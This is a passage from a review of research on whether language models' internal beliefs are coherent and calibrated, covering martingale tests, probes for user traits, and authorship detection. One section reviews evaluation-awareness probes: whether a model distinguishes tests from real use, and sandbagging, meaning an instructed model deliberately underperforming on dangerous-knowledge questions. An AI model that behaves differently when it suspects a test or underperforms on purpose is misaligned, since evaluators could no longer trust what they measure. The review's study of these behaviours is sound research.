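Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test from coins to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to list 100 answers to the same question, sampling each one independently from its own probabilities. A model that was 70% sure of C and 30% sure of A should write C about 70 times. Since each answer is one letter, they could read the exact probabilities at every step.

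For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of answers comes to summarize the model's own uncertainty. A longer list shows more clearly than a few answers whether the model tends to repeat one letter or to vary.

The early drift is partly a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt included an instruction not to condition on earlier answers. If the model had followed it, its probabilities would never have changed. The probabilities also don't necessarily become more accurate as they settle. On a test of common sense, the distribution from the lists was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question directly. Starting each list with five answers from separate direct queries reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

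Kim and colleagues then trained models to avoid the drift. Let p₁ be a model's average prediction for the next answer, p₂ its average prediction for the one after that, and so on. Their self-consistency loss is

loss = average of H(p_k₂, p_k₁) over pairs with k₁ < k₂

where H is the cross-entropy. Training holds the later prediction fixed and moves the earlier one towards it. The loss doesn't use the correct answers.

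This greatly reduced drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The effect on calibration was mixed. The table compares direct questions to the original models with the trained models, which also received five starting answers:

| Model and test | ECE, direct | ECE, trained | Log loss, direct | Log loss, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, common sense | 0.107 | 0.067 | 3.04 | 0.79 |
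| Llama, school science | 0.125 | 0.085 | 2.45 | 1.28 |
| Llama, mixed subjects | 0.246 | 0.157 | 5.49 | 1.27 |
| OLMo, common sense | 0.184 | 0.159 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| OLMo, school science | 0.194 | 0.192 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| OLMo, mixed subjects | 0.335 | 0.299 | 1.58 | 1.68 |

ECE fell in every row, but OLMo's log loss rose on all three tests. The tests had only 100 or 200 questions each, so small differences in ECE mean little. Reducing drift didn't always improve calibration. For example, adding five starting answers for the untrained Llama model on the common-sense test raised the ECE of the lists from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration.

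### Testing a belief about a fixed question

Ordinary text is seldom exchangeable, so a model may be right to react to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests models on shuffled records of two psychology experiments. In one, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carried no information. In the other, they chose between amounts of money paid at different times, and each offer depended on the previous choice. For models fine-tuned on such data, shuffling barely changed the predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second, as it should.

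A form of the martingale property holds even when the data aren't exchangeable, as long as the belief concerns something fixed. If a model gives a 0.70 probability that the writer of a message is a woman, that probability should still average 0.70 across many continuations sampled from the model. Some continuations will mention a husband or a beard and shift the probability, but these shifts should cancel out on average.

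He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this idea to step-by-step reasoning. They asked six models about future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and whether a conference had accepted a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

A Bayesian's M should be zero, because the starting belief shouldn't predict which way the belief will change. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.05 more per step than a belief of 0.3. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Random errors in the ratings of starting beliefs would push M below zero, so they can't explain the positive values.

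He et al. interpret a positive M as entrenchment, meaning that models reason towards what they already believe. On forecasting questions, set-ups with larger values of M had worse Brier scores, which supports this interpretation. But M measures only how the earlier and later beliefs disagree. In the protein task, Gemma-4-31B's immediate answer was underconfident, and reasoning corrected it. A set of such cases would also produce a positive M, even though the error was in the first answer.

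### Coherent and still miscalibrated

None of these tests checks whether a belief is accurate. If a forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5, the predictions don't depend on the order of the flips and they satisfy the martingale property, even after a thousand heads in a row.

Overreacting to evidence can pass too. Suppose an observer starts from a uniform prior and counts every flip twice. After k heads in n flips, the prediction is

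(1 + 2k)/(2 + 2n) = (½ + k)/(1 + n)

The double counting gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule with a prior worth half a head and half a tail, so both rules hold and no test of coherence can detect it. But if the coins' true biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predictions are too extreme. After four heads in four flips, the observer gives another head a probability of 0.90, while over many such coins the next flip lands heads only 83% of the time.

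## What probes read about the writer, topic and setting of ordinary text

Coherence tests cannot show whether a model's belief about a real text is accurate. Researchers need texts whose writer, topic or origin is known to test that. They have mostly used such texts to train probes and count correct readings. Very few have checked whether readings of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

### Traits of the user

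Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained logistic probes on Meta's assistant model LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat role-play users of each kind. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. On synthetic conversations kept out of training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for sex, 96% for education and 97% for status.

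Some of this accuracy may come from the role-play. When GPT-4 guessed the users' age groups from the same conversations, it agreed with the labels only 88% of the time, mostly because it confused neighbouring groups. The probe may have learned how the models that wrote the conversations distinguish a child from an adolescent, which wouldn't help with real users.

Chen and colleagues also displayed the readings beside the chat while 19 real people used the model. After six turns, the readings for age, sex and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing that every participant was an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time by the same measure, because all 19 held degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

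Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. If the age and education probes were as accurate for women as for men, the sex probe must have been about 35 percentage points less accurate for women. A strong default towards "male" would produce such a gap.

The display showed each reading as a confidence percentage, but the researchers didn't test whether these percentages were calibrated. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish each category from all the others, so the four age readings don't have to add up to 100%.

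A second set of probes, trained at the end of the user's own message, read traits slightly less accurately than the first but worked better for steering. Steering with it changed the model's answers as intended on 93% to 100% of test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set. In one case, steering towards low status made the model claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

### Whether 0.94 is the model's prior

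The sex probe that read a neutral message as male at 0.94 uses the same recipe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In log-odds, its readings were 2.75 for the neutral message, 5.5 for "dad of three" and 0 for "mum of three". Each reading is the sum of w·h, which depends on the activations, and the probe's intercept b. Treating the first term as the model's belief and the second as the probe's contribution would be arbitrary, because adding the same vector to all the activations, and adjusting b to match, would move any amount from one term to the other without changing any reading. The important question is whether the model leans towards "male" on a neutral message or the probe's zero is in the wrong place.

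Role-played training data could shift a probe's zero point, so that it no longer marks even odds between the sexes. Chen and colleagues instructed the generating model to make each conversation reflect the user's sex. Suppose it wrote women as stereotypes and men as ordinary users, so that 47% of the men's conversations contained no obvious cue but only 3% of the women's did. A conversation without cues would then favour "male" by 47 to 3, which is 2.75 in log-odds. A probe trained on equal numbers of men and women would learn to assign such a conversation a 0.94 probability of "male", even if the language model being probed favoured neither sex.

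The readings alone can't show how much of the 2.75 comes from the model and how much from the probe. Suppose the model's own prior for "male" is 0.75. Its log-odds are then 1.10, which leaves 1.65 for the probe to account for. The two phrases still shift the log-odds by 2.75 in opposite directions, since a change to the intercept moves all three readings equally:

| Assumed reading for a neutral message | "Dad of three" | "Mum of three" |
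|---|---|---|
| 0.94, as the probe gives it | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 0.75, a weaker lean | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 0.50, no lean | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Correcting the intercept makes the estimate for "mum of three" much more plausible, but it can't correct the weight given to the evidence. Even in the last row, the estimated chance that a self-described mum is a man is 6%.

Researchers could estimate the model's prior for the user's sex by having it continue many neutral messages in the user's voice and counting how often the writer turns out to be a man. Asking the model directly would be an imperfect test, because something like the order of the options may sway its answer. Retraining the probe on neutral messages from real users wouldn't reveal the prior, because the probe's average reading would match the share of men among those users.

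The same experiment measured how small edits changed the readings, using 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature. Adding an emoji moved the sex reading by 0.62 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. A shift of 0.62 would lower a reading of 0.94 only to 0.89. Still, one emoji switched the reading from male to female in 15% of the messages, so some readings must have started much closer to the boundary or shifted far more than average. In a message about turbulence on a long flight, an emoji lowered the probability of "male" from 0.88 to 0.10, a shift of 4.2. That is more than "mum of three" shifted the reading, although many men use emojis and very few call themselves mums.

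Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on the probes' readings of any trait. Probes retrained on three other models showed a similar pattern of sensitivities, with rank correlations of about 0.9. This suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to one small model, but if all the probes were trained on the same labelled conversations, it could also reflect stereotypes in those conversations.

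### Names, jobs and dating profiles

Names and jobs allow a better check, because official statistics show how strongly they indicate a person's sex. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained linear probes on four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. In the 2,500 training dialogues, users stated whether they were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. The dialogues also mentioned other people with different traits, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to detect the user's traits rather than those of anyone in the text.

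On direct statements, the AUROC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for the smallest. The researchers then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation. For Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the AUROC was 0.989 for sex from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames, judged against US census records. In the three larger models, sex readings from occupations had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job. Class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

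The probes had learned only from direct statements, so the link between nursing and women must have come from the models rather than from the probes' labels. OLMo2-1B's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check where that model got the link. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of women among people in each occupation in that text, as expected if the model had learned the statistics of its corpus.

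Like AUROC, these correlations don't measure calibration. The probes were trained only on users who stated their traits and users who gave no information about them, so they saw no examples for which 0.6 was the right reading. The data needed for a calibration test were available, since the share of women in an occupation is close to the right posterior for a worker who mentions only their job. The paper reports how well the readings correlated with these shares, but not how much they differed from them.

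*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, did score probabilities, but took them from a model's output instead of a probe. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles and asked it about the author. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the categories, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the ordinary score when there are two categories. They then recalibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency while keeping the order of the forecasts.

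| Trait | Accuracy | Brier score from always giving the population shares | Brier score of GPT-3.5 | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The model was well calibrated for education and ethnicity, where the correction made no improvement. Its probabilities for sex were informative but overconfident. For age, its guesses were right more often than the 53% achieved by always naming the larger group, so it was using real evidence, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities scored worse than ignoring the profile.

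The figures for sexual orientation are inconsistent. The post reports that 93% of authors belonged to the largest group. If so, always predicting the population shares should score about 0.13, not 0.29, and even the recalibrated probabilities were worse than ignoring the text.

Gendered words explained little of the accuracy in predicting a writer's sex. In one comparison, removing profiles that contained such words lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays about set topics, which reveal less about their writers.

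### When a reading is an amount

For some properties, a probe's reading between 0 and 1 can describe how much of a text has that property. For instance, a reading of 0.6 may mean that a document is 60% about sport, which is easy to confuse with a 60% chance that the document is about sport.

*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) looked for such topic mixtures in GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. It defined the mixtures with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model in which each document has its own mix of topics. LDA generates each word by drawing a topic at random from the mix and then drawing a word from that topic. Word order plays no part, so the words in a document are exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem suggests that a model that predicts them well should infer the mix.

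Researchers fitted LDA, a topic model, with 20 topics to two text collections and trained linear probes on language models to recover the topic mixture LDA estimated for each document. On Wikipedia articles, the best probe named the same main topic as LDA 88.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a probe on an untrained GPT-2. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 62.9% and 27.3%. Model size made little difference, and GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did nearly as well as Llama 2 with 7 billion.

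A probe could succeed here by detecting individual words alone. In a test on artificial documents with five known topics, a simple word-based classifier found the main topic 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than a probe on a transformer trained on those documents (82.8%). Zhang and colleagues therefore trained five transformers, each on documents with a different set of topics, and probed each one for all five sets. The probes worked well only for the topics their transformer had learned, so the transformers encoded more than which words appeared.

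On the Wikipedia articles, the total variation distance between the whole decoded mixture and LDA's was 0.09 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for the untrained network. This distance is more informative than accuracy, but it doesn't measure the calibration of a belief. One reader could be sure that a document is 60% about sport, while another could think it equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Both would expect the next word to come from the sports topic with probability 0.6, and the probe would give 0.6 for both. To tell them apart, a probe would have to recover a distribution over mixtures.

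Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B to detect whether a person or a machine wrote a text. One version, which averages the scores from separate probes on every layer, had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 across 16 datasets and matched or beat all 16 rival detectors. When the test data came from a different domain, language, generating model or writing task than the training data, its average AUROC for each dataset still ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

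Quaremba and colleagues are among the few to report calibration. On four datasets, the averaged probe had an ECE between 0.005 and 0.010, and a single probe on all the layers together had an ECE between 0.000 and 0.007. But the AUROC on these datasets was almost 1. A probe that separates the classes completely can give almost every text a probability near 0 or 1 and be right each time, so its ECE can be very low even though its intermediate probabilities have not been tested. The harder datasets would have been a better test, as would short texts. When the researchers trained and tested on only the first 25 characters of scientific abstracts, the AUROC was 0.85, and it passed 0.99 at 200 characters. Measuring calibration at each length would have shown whether the probe's confidence rose in line with its accuracy.

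The calibration also holds only when half of the texts are machine-written, as they were in the test data. If 5% of the posts on a website were machine-written and nothing else differed, a reading of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of 0.32.

Even this probe's score partly reflects how much an AI contributed to the text. When the researchers applied the probe to human texts that an AI had edited lightly or heavily, the score rose with the extent of the editing, although the training labels were only "human" and "machine". A middling score could therefore reflect either uncertainty about who wrote the text or contributions from both a human and an AI.

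### Emotions in stories

To study a model's beliefs about stories, Bigelow and colleagues used the model's own judgments as the target, because a story's sadness has no official label. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and divided by 10.

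In one story, a boy finds a lantern, falls into a hole, discovers frightened creatures in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers when he succeeds. The researchers separately recorded the model's activations while it read the story without any question about emotions, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings. On 500 new stories, the probes' root mean square error was 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1.

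This shows that the activations largely determine the ratings before anyone asks for them. An error of 0.09 is more impressive the more the ratings vary. The probes account for 80% of the variation if the ratings' standard deviation is 0.20, but only 19% if it is 0.10.

The probes' raw predictions were systematically too high in some ranges and too low in others. Bigelow and colleagues corrected most of this with isotonic regression fitted on the training stories. The corrected probes are calibrated to the model's own ratings, so if the model rates every story as too sad, the probes will too. The average rating also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. An average of 0.5 could come from a model that is sure the story is moderately sad, or from one that gives equal probability to the lowest and highest ratings. The probabilities of the individual ratings would distinguish these cases, but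 the probes predicted only the average.

They then tried to change the ratings by adding the probes' directions to the activations. Doing this at a single layer had almost no effect on the ratings. The probes' readings changed at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers. When they added the directions across several neighbouring layers, the change lasted to the output. A different steering vector, the average activation for strong examples of an emotion minus the average for weak ones, worked at a single layer. As with the fractal beliefs in small transformers, a direction that measures a quantity well may not work well for changing it.

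Steering towards one emotion, such as sadness, also affected others, increasing anger and reducing happiness. The size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the emotions were in a map built from the model's ratings. Bigelow and colleagues call this entanglement. It may be appropriate, because sad stories are often angry too, so a reader who becomes more convinced that a story is sad should also expect more anger. Testing whether the side effects are too large would require comparing them with how often the emotions occur together.

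### Whether the prompt looks like a test

Another latent variable is the setting of a conversation, such as whether a real user is talking to the model or a developer is testing it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They subtracted the average activation for "deployment" examples from the average for "testing" examples and used the difference as a probe. They made one probe per layer for each of six training sets, which gave 480 probes across the model's 80 layers, and kept the best one from each training set. On labelled prompts, these six had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83.

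The researchers chose the best layers using the same labelled prompts, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The probe they continued with scored 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.60 for one that counted special characters. The probe was trained on pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it knew it was being tested, followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Its direction might therefore partly represent agreement, although agreement wouldn't easily explain why the probe works on prompts that don't mention testing.

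This kind of probe gives a ranking score, not a probability. It multiplies the activations by the direction and averages over the tokens. Training with log loss would have tied the scores to frequencies, but subtracting averages doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues turned the score into a verdict by choosing the threshold that maximised the share of tests detected plus the share of real uses recognised. They then applied it to four sets of prompts meant to detect deception:

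| Prompts | Share above the "test" threshold |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| Lying about facts | 37% |

The 100% counts a prompt just above the threshold the same as one far above it, so it doesn't show that the model was certain it was being tested. The threshold also doesn't account for how common tests are. If only one conversation in a thousand is a test, a prompt can look much more like a test than an ordinary conversation does and still probably be real.

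Steering along the probe directions also had little effect. The researchers told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the probing on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew with size. Each probe was scored by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2, which means the probe ranked tests below real uses, counted as much as 0.8. The researchers reported only the best layer for each model, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, partly because these didn't follow the trend. The results suggest that larger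 models separate tests from real uses more clearly, but the evidence for the claimed power law is weak. Comparing finished models can't show when the distinction develops during training, or whether it comes from pretraining or post-training.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

A researcher chose the property that each of these probes looks for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead looked for the shape that a belief should have. In small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, beliefs over three states lie in a triangle. Levinson searched for triangles and their counterparts with more corners, called simplexes, in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained on ordinary text.

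The search used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at one layer. Levinson grouped features whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional space, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For each group, Levinson used another network to try to express the activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, which would be the corners of the simplex. Thirteen groups looked promising, eleven with three corners and two with four. When Levinson sorted the features at random into groups of the same sizes, only three groups passed the same screening.

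On a small network trained on five hidden processes at once, the method found a separate group of features for each process, with an average R-squared of 0.61 for the known beliefs. But a triangle in a large model doesn't necessarily represent a belief, because three features that respond to three different kinds of text could form one even if the model never represents a mixture of them. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does.

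Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, first with texts near the corners and then with texts in the interior:

| Groups | Tested | Position predicts better near the corners | Position predicts better in the interior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 13 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Random groups | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five candidates passed at least one test, and Levinson treats the contrast with the random groups as the central result. The contrast is weak because there were only three random groups. If each had the same chance of passing as the candidates, 5 in 13, all three would fail 23% of the time. Comparing the simplex with a single feature also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single feature provides only one. Comparing it with the best pair of features would be fairer.

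Steering further supported only one candidate, whose corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner, another model judged that the continuation matched that corner's description 42% of the time, the highest score of any group, compared with 36% for the best random group. However, most texts near a corner were near the second-person one, and the judge could hardly ever recognise them as second-person text. In the interior, where the activations should lie when the model is unsure between the corners, their position predicted the next token worse than the best single feature did.

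The candidate with the clearest predictive advantage had corners with no consistent meaning. Its position predicted all 50 tokens better than any single feature did, both near the corners and in the interior. It might represent a belief about something hard to name, or combine several unrelated properties of the text. Levinson argues that telling these possibilities apart requires text whose position in the simplex someone can reliably label.

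## Whether a model's answers use the beliefs that probes decode

Probing studies of ordinary text seldom ask the model directly about what the probe decodes, or check whether changing the activations changes the model's answer. Two studies from 2026 combine probing with both of these tests in the same models, one using texts of known origin and the other using a task with an exact posterior.

### Asking a model who wrote a text

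In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages (each cut to 25 words), 103 segments of newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, and measured each answer as the log-odds of "KI" (German for "AI") against "Mensch" ("human").

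Counting right answers would reveal little, because many models gave the same answer to nearly every text. Suppose a model's log-odds for "AI" average −3 on AI texts and −4 on human texts. It almost always answers "human", yet it does respond to the difference. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, therefore separates *sensitivity*, which is how well the log-odds distinguish the classes, from *bias*, which is a lean towards one answer on every text. Laubrock's measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

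d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the log-odds in both classes follow normal curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1.

Adding 3.5 to all the log-odds in the example would remove the bias without changing d′. When d′ is negative, no such correction can help, because human texts get higher log-odds for "AI" than AI texts do. These are some of the results:

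| Source of the judgment | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | −0.36 | −0.02 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | −0.81 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | −0.68 | −0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B, post-trained | 0.28 | −0.45 | −0.44 |

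The probes read the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, so the information was available there. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. The probes may therefore have detected vocabulary and style rather than an inference about who wrote the text.

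A model can rank texts backwards because the signs of AI writing differ between genres. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the probes for the Gemma and Qwen models also ranked the chats backwards, with a d′ of around −0.5. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in the chats, long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate.

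The two commercial models that wrote the AI chat messages also rarely recognised their own, with GPT-5.4 labelling at most 7% of its messages as AI and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so its errors came largely from a bias towards answering "human".

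### How post-training changed the answers

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version on the same prompt. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). A drop of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, to about 0.41.

The result is more reliable on average than for any particular model. The mean change in d′ across three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In models with released intermediate versions, most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations.

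Laubrock also put labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples improved most models, which suggests that part of the problem was a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. But the post-trained model remained worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

### Responding to a stated base rate

Because d′ depends only on ranking, it can't reveal whether the log-odds are the right size. Laubrock tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the share of AI texts in the study. If a reader takes that share as the prior, raising it from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of "AI" by

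ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

for every text, whatever the text contains. This makes it possible to check one part of Bayes' rule without knowing the correct posterior for any text.

The next table converts some of the measured shifts into probabilities. It assumes a text that favours neither answer and log-odds centred on zero.

| Reader | Shift in log-odds | Probability of "AI" at a stated 20% | At a stated 80% |
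|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 1.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 3.67 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 10.65 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount, much as base models in the coin-flip experiments made little use of a stated bias. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted too little, by 1.21. The shift should also be the same for every text. It nearly was in the base models but varied considerably after post-training.

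The size of the overreaction depends on the wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so some of the overreaction may come from that overall scale rather than from extra weight on the base rate. Either way, their answer probabilities are poor posteriors. The comparison is less reliable for the base models, because they often put only about half of their probability on the two answer words.

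### Stitching and patching

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same design and start from the same weights, so researchers can exchange parts between them. *Stitching* joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. Laubrock did this with Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model with 32 layers, on the textbook summaries:

| Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
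| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

Each hybrid resembled the version that supplied its lower layers, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the answer. Similarly, in OLMo 2, placing six fine-tuned layers below base layers was enough to produce the full decline. However, both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two originals, so joining the versions has some effect of its own. On factual statements, where fine-tuning had made little difference, the hybrids stayed close to the originals.

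Laubrock used *activation patching* to exchange activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model at chosen positions in the prompt. This meant running one version on a prompt, storing its residual stream after a given layer, and inserting part of it into the other version's run on the same prompt. Halfway through the network, exchanging activations at the text's tokens changed almost nothing, but exchanging those after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the versions. With this second exchange, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and the fine-tuned model rose from −0.04 to 0.41.

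This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed how the later positions use the text. Probe results also support this. At the text positions, a probe trained on one version of the model worked almost as well on the other, but at the last position, in the upper third of the network, d′ fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 on average.

Patching shows where the difference lies at a given layer, but not where the model computed it. By the middle of the network, attention has already moved information from the text to the positions after it. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own activations carried part of the difference, but in OLMo 2 they carried none. In four of the six families, new probes trained on the last position also did worse on at least one collection after post-training, so the models lost some information there as well as misreading some.

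### Negated statements and added labels

Post-training can also bring a model's answers closer to what a probe decodes. Laubrock gave the same models true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe separated true from false perfectly, which on 748 pairs of statements corresponds to a d′ of 4.54. The base models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

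In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe's direction represented whether the city and country belong together, so the base models may not have represented the effect of the word "not". In the fine-tuned models, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

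As with authorship, patching located the improvement from fine-tuning in the tokens after the statement, from about the middle of the network onwards. In earlier layers, the models differed. Patching in the fine-tuned activations of the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 in OLMo 2, while in three other models the peak was between 19% and 45%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as how it answers.

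Post-training may have helped with negation and harmed judgments of authorship because of the examples in the training data. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether examples of authorship judgments matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 such judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from AI.

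| Labels in the added judgments | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgments added | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but reversed them on chats. A probe trained on chats could still separate the two classes of chat in the fine-tuned model, with a d′ of 1.32. But the model's answers on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the readings of another probe, which Laubrock had fitted to news articles in the base model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The model had apparently learned to answer from a signal for AI-written news that it already encoded, even on chats, where that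 signal tends to give the wrong answer.

The experiment shows that a few labels can determine how a model uses what it encodes. It doesn't explain the original decline, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline. That run used only 2% of the original data and adjusted the weights in a more limited way.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well models recall obligations set out in the prompt, and suggests that post-training can affect probe accuracy and recall together or separately. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised a probe's accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 and cut recall failures from 194 to 58 per 400. In a version of OLMo 3 trained on code by reinforcement learning, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while the probe's accuracy showed no trend.

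### Learning from an ideal assistant

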